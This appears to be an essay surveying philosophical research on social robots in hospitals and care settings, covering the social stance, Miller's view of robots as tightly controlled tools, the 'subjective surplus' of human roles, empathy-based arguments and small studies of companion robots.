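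They build on Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we expect a dry branch to snap because of what it is made of. From the *design stance*, we expect a lift to go to another floor because that is its purpose. From the *intentional stance*, we expect a rabbit to run away because it believes that we are a threat and wants to avoid threats. Each stance is useful where the previous one becomes too cumbersome, and the intentional stance can become cumbersome too. For example, a tired man hurries to an office early in the morning and then, though he is late, stands still at a red light. It is easier to understand him if we know that he has a job, that his employer expects him at eight, and that people have to stop at red lights. Fernández Castro and colleagues call this the *social stance*, in which we explain behaviour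 by norms, roles and institutions as well as by beliefs and desires.

Their main example is a robot crossing a room towards the exit. Two people are talking in the middle of the room, with plenty of space between them. From the intentional stance, we would expect the robot to take the shortest path, which runs between the two. Instead it goes around them. An observer who assumes that the robot is following a norm against walking between people in conversation can explain the detour. If such explanations consistently improve the observer's predictions, the authors think it is legitimate to call the robot social.

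A single detour proves little, since the robot may keep a wide distance from every obstacle. One could test this by replacing the two people with pillars, or by having them stand back to back in silence. If the robot then goes straight between them, the norm explains the detour better than a safety margin does. An engineer who wrote the rule into the robot's navigation software could still predict this behaviour from the design stance. The robot would then be social for a visitor but not obviously for its builder. The authors discuss a related worry, that people who know what a robot is made of may refuse to see it as an agent. They answer that we readily ascribe goals to animals, and even to shapes moving on a screen. This shows that people can take the intentional stance, but not that an engineer would gain anything by it.

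The authors then list five requirements for being a social agent in a minimal sense:

1. **Intentional agency.** Observers can interpret its behaviour as rationally motivated by beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. **Sensitivity to other agents.** It can tell agents from mere objects and changes its behaviour when agents are present.
3. **A tendency to interact.** It seeks contact with other agents and shows some interest in what they do.
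4. **Normative understanding.** It can see its own and others' behaviour in the light of social norms, and adjust its own to fit them.
5. **Normative evaluation and regulation.** It can judge an action by a norm and respond suitably, for example by approving, objecting or asking for reasons.

The robot in the example meets the first two requirements and perhaps part of the fourth. Nothing in the story suggests that it seeks company or would react if somebody else barged through the conversation. It is not yet a social agent by the list, although it may be one by the earlier test of successful prediction. The authors do not comment on this. Perhaps the list is best taken as a goal for designers and the test as a guide for observers, but a robot can still meet only one of them.

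Neither standard mentions responsibility. Hakli and his co-authors deliberately left out what they call the "personal stance", in which we treat something as conscious, able to use language and fit to be held responsible. They excluded consciousness because it need not show in behaviour, and language because many animals interact socially without it. To predict that the robot will go around the two people, an observer has to suppose that it follows a norm, but need not suppose that it would deserve blame for going between them. If the 2016 argument is right, the robot would not deserve blame, because its engineers installed whatever makes it follow the norm.

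Hakli combined the two positions in a talk for the International Social Ontology Society, whose abstract is in ISOS's *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020). He argued that, strictly speaking, robots have no commitments or obligations, are not proper objects of trust and do not take part in joint action. Engineers can nevertheless program them to behave as if they did, and people can take them as social partners "for instrumental purposes". This also answers the problem of 2014, since Gilbert can keep her requirements for social interaction in the strict sense, while people can go on talking about conversations with robots because it helps them deal with the machines.

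The answer depends on reading the stances as useful ways of speaking, which Dennett refused to do. It leaves open whether a robot that met all five requirements would *really* be social. This helps designers, because they don't need to copy the human mind. The answer is less satisfactory for the fifth requirement, because Fernández Castro and colleagues connect evaluation and regulation with recognising others as agents who demand respect. A robot could be programmed to say "please don't interrupt them" without recognising anyone in that sense, and by their instrumental standard this might be enough.

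It is also uncertain whether people can use the social stance without believing too much about the robot. The authors warn that a robot's cheerful greeting tends to make people expect other human capacities too. They hope that a clear list of minimal capacities will help to prevent this, but they did not test it. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can in principle ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking that it really has any, but he also notes that few experiments have been designed to study whether people think robots have minds. Strasser and a co-author (2023) are more pessimistic. They argue in the Helsinki proceedings that the intentional stance already makes it too easy to ascribe full moral agency to a machine by accident. If ascribing beliefs and desires has that effect, talk of norms and blame would presumably make the mistake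 easier still.

The social stance is also coarse. Fernández Castro and colleagues concede that it does not distinguish how, or how much, a robot's capacities differ from a person's. Seibt makes such distinctions in OASIS, a framework for describing social interactions with robots. The handbook that Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov (2026) edited has a chapter on OASIS next to Hakli's chapter on the social stance.

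In the 2020 paper, an observer who takes the social stance may refer to institutions, as with the man and his job, but none of the five requirements mentions institutions or roles. The authors expressly set aside a "cultural stance" that would require an agent to understand them. A hospital robot could therefore meet all five requirements, and politely steer around a nurse talking to a patient, without understanding what a nurse is.

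## What the Helsinki contributors disagreed about

Several contributors to the Helsinki meeting disagreed about whether a robot could ever hold a position such as a nurse's. A robot that took over that position would probably need to understand what a nurse is, although one that only fetched medicines from the hospital pharmacy would not.

### Miller's case for treating robots as tools

In *Robots, Institutional Roles and Collective Ends* (2023), Miller argued that robots in institutions are, or ought to be, instruments under tight human control. Miller made the argument at greater length in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025).

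It depends on Miller's distinction between organisations and institutions. He defines an organisation as any structure in which people coordinate their work towards a shared end. An institution also serves a collective good, such as health, knowledge or security. An organisational role therefore consists of tasks, while an institutional role also brings rights and duties, many of them moral. For example, police officers have a right to arrest offenders because the community needs security.

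Miller thinks robots can come close to filling organisational roles. His example is two men lifting a piano onto a truck. They act jointly because each man intentionally lifts one end, and does so only if he believes the other is doing his part. Both also want the piano on the truck, and each knows all this about the other. Miller holds that a robot has no wants or beliefs, but does have a function. If a robot replaces one of the men, getting the piano onto the truck achieves the other man's end and fulfils the robot's function. A robot that regularly did such work, and adapted to small changes in its surroundings, might occupy a simple role in a warehouse.

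Miller sees two obstacles to anything more. One is that robots cannot choose their ultimate ends, only the means to ends that people program in. Institutions, however, have to keep working out what their ends require. In 1945 "winning the war" was a vague goal, and politicians, planners, aircrew and scientists all helped decide what it would mean. Nobody had built or used an atomic bomb before, so past data could not have predicted the decision to use one in any detail.

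This is a good reason not to make a robot a general or a hospital director, but a weaker one not to make it a porter. Human porters also get most of their goals from other people, and they still have a role in the hospital.

The other obstacle is moral, and most of Miller's conclusion depends on it. Robots do not care about anything, so a robot that follows a rule against killing does not follow it for the rule's sake. Nobody can have authority over a robot, only control. A ward manager can give a nurse an instruction that the nurse is obliged to follow, and can ask the nurse for a justification afterwards. The manager can only operate a robot, reprogram it or switch it off.

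Engineers might try to replace a moral rule with something a robot can detect. Instead of "do not intentionally kill innocent people", a military robot might have the rule "do not fire at anyone who is unarmed or not wearing this uniform". Miller raises several objections:

- Spies and terrorists hide the signs the robot looks for, and change their behaviour once they know what those signs are.
- Duties conflict, often in situations that do not recur, and somebody has to weigh them.
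- Moral principles depend on one another. Whether soldiers may expose civilians to a risk depends partly on whether the attack is necessary.
- Something outside the immediate situation, such as another battle, may override the rule.
- A principle like fairness requires different things of a teacher and a police officer.

Similar problems would arise in a hospital. The rule "Do not wake sleeping patients" is a reasonable substitute for being considerate, but it fails when a patient is sleeping much too deeply and needs to be woken.

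These objections are strongest against robots that follow short, precise rules. Miller says that robots lack general intelligence and are restricted to such rules in narrow domains, but this claim has dated quickly. Language models now work with loosely worded instructions in many fields, and engineers can use one to run a robot. Miller deliberately analysed only existing robots, which avoids the reply that worried Hakli and Mäkelä, that engineers will simply build in whatever capacity is missing. But parts of the argument must then be rechecked with each generation of machines. The point about acting for the sake of a rule does not date in the same way, because it concerns the robot's motives rather than its performance.

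### What a person adds to a role

Seibt, Damholdt and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the Subjective Surplus in Social Role Performance*, left the answer open. If a role is only a codified set of tasks, a robot that performs all the tasks performs the role. They thought we could not tell what we would gain or lose by using such a robot until we knew whether the role, in that setting, requires capacities traditionally associated with human subjectivity. We would also need to know whether the role allows or requires the individual variation that those capacities make possible, which they call the "subjective surplus".

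Two nurses who follow the same procedure on a medication round may each do something it does not include. One might joke with the patients, and the other might notice that a man has not touched his breakfast. Seibt and her co-authors acknowledge that such additions can also do harm. A nurse may be short with patients he dislikes, and most people would prefer as little personal variation as possible in the marking of examinations. A robot might therefore improve one role and impoverish another, even within the same building.

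To find out, the paper proposes Integrative Social Robotics, a method for studying how people in a given institution perceive the surplus and what function it has there. It focuses especially on empathy, sympathy and spontaneity, which have traditionally been considered indispensable. Perception and function need separate evidence, though. Patients may value a chat that has no effect on their recovery, and may never notice the glance that lets staff catch a bad reaction to a drug. Interviews would show that patients value the chat, but would miss the usefulness of the glance.

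Another group of contributors to *Social Robots in Social Institutions* found some evidence that the setting matters. They had professional caregivers try remotely operated robotic arms for bedside nursing tasks, then interviewed them. The German caregivers asked whether a relationship of personal trust could survive, and worried about the patient's dignity. Those from other countries generally judged the arms by a collective principle of care. If that difference is typical, what a nurse adds may not be the same everywhere. But the difference could also come from training or workplace habits, which are hard to separate from culture in interviews.

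Several authors have argued that robots should not replace doctors, because good care requires empathy and robots cannot be empathic. Malbois (2023), in *Two issues with the empathy-based argument against robot-physicians*, questions two assumptions behind this argument. The first is that empathy must be necessary for good care because it is highly beneficial. But a surgeon with a cold manner may still treat a patient well, even if a warm one would be better. The second is that if human doctors need empathy, robot doctors need it too. But even if a human doctor needs empathy to notice that a patient is frightened, a robot might detect the fear from the patient's voice and pulse, without sharing or imagining it.

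Malbois concludes only that the argument is less convincing than it seemed, and that we need to know more about what good care is. In related work with Hurst-Majno, Malbois divides empathy into components and examines the limits of each one's contribution to care. The division should help, since a machine may be able to reproduce one component and not another.

Malbois's second criticism also bears on Miller's view that beings without moral emotions arguably cannot make genuine moral judgements. Perhaps humans need emotions to make such judgements and other agents would not. Miller could answer that the other agents would not be making moral judgements, but then the dispute is partly about what "moral judgement" means, and a hospital might reasonably care more about whether the decisions were good.

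A later objection concerns recognition rather than empathy. The *Hastings Center Report* article *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* cites a study in which people perceived the language model GPT-4 as more empathetic than human physicians. The article argues that a chatbot still cannot give patients recognition, in Hegel's sense of two parties acknowledging each other, and that honesty and respect for autonomy presuppose this. The argument avoids Malbois's first criticism because it presents recognition as a precondition of good care and not merely as a benefit. A version of her second criticism could still apply, since a patient may be entitled to recognition from somebody at the clinic without being entitled to it from the person or machine that reads the scan.

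### Building a robot that can cope at work

Hakli's own contribution is more practical. He wrote *Roboticists' Perspective on Social Robots in Social Institutions* with Aurélie Clodic, Ely Repiso-Polo and Kathleen Belhassein after a workshop at the meeting. The question in its subtitle is how to design social robots that can operate in complex social environments. Designers can make progress on that question without deciding whether the robot will hold a role, since even a robot that is only a tool may have to recognise that a nurse, but not a visitor, can send it to the pharmacy.

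Rachid Alami's plenary talk gives an idea of how much engineering it takes for a robot to share a task with just one person. The robot has to work out what the person can see and reach, keep separate models of what each of them knows, and account for the person in its plans. For example, if it moves a tray while the nurse is out of the room, it should expect the nurse to look for it in the old place.

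Brinck (2023), a philosopher at Lund University, doubted in *Social Robots for Social Institutions* that either of the two dominant approaches would enable a robot to do much in an institution. In the belief-desire-intention approach, programmers represent people's mental states and have the machine draw logical inferences from them. This works well for simulating a city's traffic. In affective robotics, they build machines that display emotion and react to it, which keeps people engaged. Brinck thought both approaches leave out much of what happens when colleagues work together.

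Brinck illustrates this with Sarah Bro Trasmundi's research on an emergency team at a Danish hospital. Team members have to know the rules and who is senior to whom. They also have to know when and where to look, how to move around each other in a cramped room, and how to read uncertainty in a colleague's posture. Much of this takes years to learn, and manuals cover little of it.

Brinck proposes that the robot rely less on internal reasoning and more on its surroundings. According to the theory of distributed cognition, people do part of their thinking with the things around them. The order of the instruments on a tray, for instance, can remind everyone of the next step. A robot that shares this space can use the same cues. It would learn the job on site with the nurse who oversees it and the person it looks after, adapt differently to each, and keep learning.

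Brinck did not test the proposal, and it has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. A robot that learns from the staff can pick up their bad habits, and its behavior may change considerably after a hospital has approved it. Miller wants robots confined to narrowly defined tasks under tight control, but Brinck thinks that a robot with fixed constraints will stall when something new happens, as it regularly does on a ward. If both are right, any robot safe enough to use in an institution will be too inflexible to be of much use there.

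### Evidence from homes and wards

Two other studies in the proceedings concern the people who would live or work with the machines. In one, 33 elderly people kept Pleo, a robot dinosaur, for two weeks and could use it as they liked. Some lived independently and others with assistance, including in nursing homes. Beforehand, the researchers asked them open questions about what they thought the robot could do and how it would affect their lives. Afterwards, the participants rated how far each of their expectations had come true on a seven-point scale and gave another interview.

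They had expected Pleo to behave almost like a living being. Participants generally expected some therapeutic effect, and those living with assistance looked forward to having fun with it. Bad experiences were fairly common. Some people felt too responsible for the robot, some lost interest, and some became angry or frustrated.

The study is small, and two weeks is long enough for novelty to wear off but too short to show what replaces it. It compared expectations with experience, so we cannot tell from it whether a cat or a weekly visitor would have done better. Pleo was also a companion with no duties, so we can infer little about a robot nurse. Some participants evidently felt that they owed something to the robot, which suggests a burden that is easy to overlook in the debate about roles, where philosophers usually ask what a robot owes to people.

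More recent work with another companion robot, LOVOT, had similarly mixed results. In *Heartstrings and Hardware*, Abbasian and Ashar describe how researchers at the University of British Columbia invited people with dementia and their family carers to hold and observe the robot. Participants reported joy and curiosity, but also hesitation.

The other Helsinki study drew on interviews and workshops with care workers. The ethicists who wrote it work alongside robot developers. They describe a vision of robots relieving the staff shortage by replacing or assisting carers. Professionals have more or less abandoned the idea that robots will do genuine care, because it is neither technically feasible nor compatible with good practice, but they still expect robots to ease the care crisis somehow. The care workers questioned this expectation too. The ethicists conclude that robots in care seem limited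 to a merely instrumental role, which is roughly what Miller recommends, although they regard it as a severe restriction on social robotics.

Care workers know the job better than philosophers do, but they have an interest in keeping it. They were also judging the idea of a care robot more than a machine they had worked with for years. Some Oxford ethicists later reached a similar position. In the University of Oxford's *How concerned should we be about carebots* (2025), Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green writes that such robots may become "care collaborators", but will be only one technological component of care.

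### Control and moral status

Miller's demand for tight control conflicts with another plenary paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanoid Robots, and Old and New Control Problems* (Nyholm, 2022). It contrasts the old worry that people will lose control of advanced AI with a new worry that complete control over a humanlike robot may itself be objectionable. Nyholm (2022) develops this new worry in *A new control problem?*, arguing that it is wrong for one person to control another completely, and that a robot that looks and behaves like a person can symbolise a person. Wanting complete control over such a robot can therefore symbolise something wrong, even if the robot has no mind and nobody wrongs it.

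This creates a dilemma, since a robot outside human control may be dangerous. Nyholm mainly advises against making robots humanlike without a very strong reason. Controlling other kinds of AI can even be admirable. If a hospital pursues its own goals through an AI system, the system is arguably an extension of the hospital's agency, and controlling it is a form of self-control. Miller could accept all of this for a medication trolley. If a robot has a face and a voice, the symbolic objection seems too weak to outweigh a patient's safety, but it gives the hospital a reason to buy the trolley instead.

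Some philosophers go further and hold that robots can gain moral status from how people respond to them. Gorr (2022), in *How We Respond to Robots and Whether It Matters Morally*, finds accounts of this kind in the work of John Danaher, Mark Coeckelbergh and Robert Sparrow, and argues that they face more problems than the usual view that moral status depends on a being's capacities. One difficulty is that if the residents of one care home love their robot and those of another ignore an identical model, it is strange to say that only the loved robot can be wronged.

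Gorr's criticism does not defeat Nyholm's argument, because that argument does not give the robot any status. The criticism also does not defeat another contributor's argument in the proceedings for granting humanoid robots negative rights, such as freedom from violence, to protect human character. That argument depends instead on the empirical claim that people who mistreat humanlike robots become worse people.

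### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement over whether a role requires moral judgement is about how to define "role". Miller builds moral rights and duties into the definition of an institutional role, so a machine that is not a moral agent cannot hold one. A hospital needs to know how far it can separate a nurse's tasks from a nurse's judgement. Researchers could record the decisions made on a ward over several months and count how many the written procedures did not cover, and how many of those involved a moral consideration. If a medication round almost never called for judgement, a robot could take it over as an organisational role. Researchers would then have to compare wards with and without the robot, to see whether things nurses used to notice on the round now went unnoticed. That comparison would measure part of what Seibt and her colleagues call the surplus.

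It is harder to test whether behaving according to norms is enough, because Miller makes two claims. The first is that robots will not comply reliably when following a rule would not serve its purpose. Experimenters can check this by giving robots and nurses the same unfamiliar cases and having experienced staff judge the responses without knowing whose they are. No such experiment could refute the second claim, that even perfect compliance would not be moral action. Fernández Castro and colleagues, who introduced the social stance, think compliance is most of what matters. A hospital could agree with them about the medication round and with Miller about telling a family that a patient has died.

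Miller holds that only a robot's operators, designers and owners can be accountable for its errors. This fits Hakli and Mäkelä's view but not Gogoshin's. Even if only people can be accountable for a wrong dose, someone still has to decide which people. Brinck's proposal makes that decision harder, because a nurse who helped train the robot may have taught it the mistake.

Brinck cites an experiment by Francesca Ciardo and colleagues in which people who ascribed intentional agency to a robot felt less strongly that they were causing their own actions. Brinck takes this to indicate that the human shares responsibility with the robot, but the experiment shows at most that people *feel* less responsible. If Miller is right, they are as responsible as before but less inclined to act responsibly. Researchers could test how serious this problem is by comparing how quickly nurses step in when a robot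 is about to make a mistake with how quickly they step in when a human trainee is. How to divide liability between the nurse, the hospital and the manufacturer is a matter for legislators and courts, and a hospital would be wise to specify the division in its contract before using the robot.
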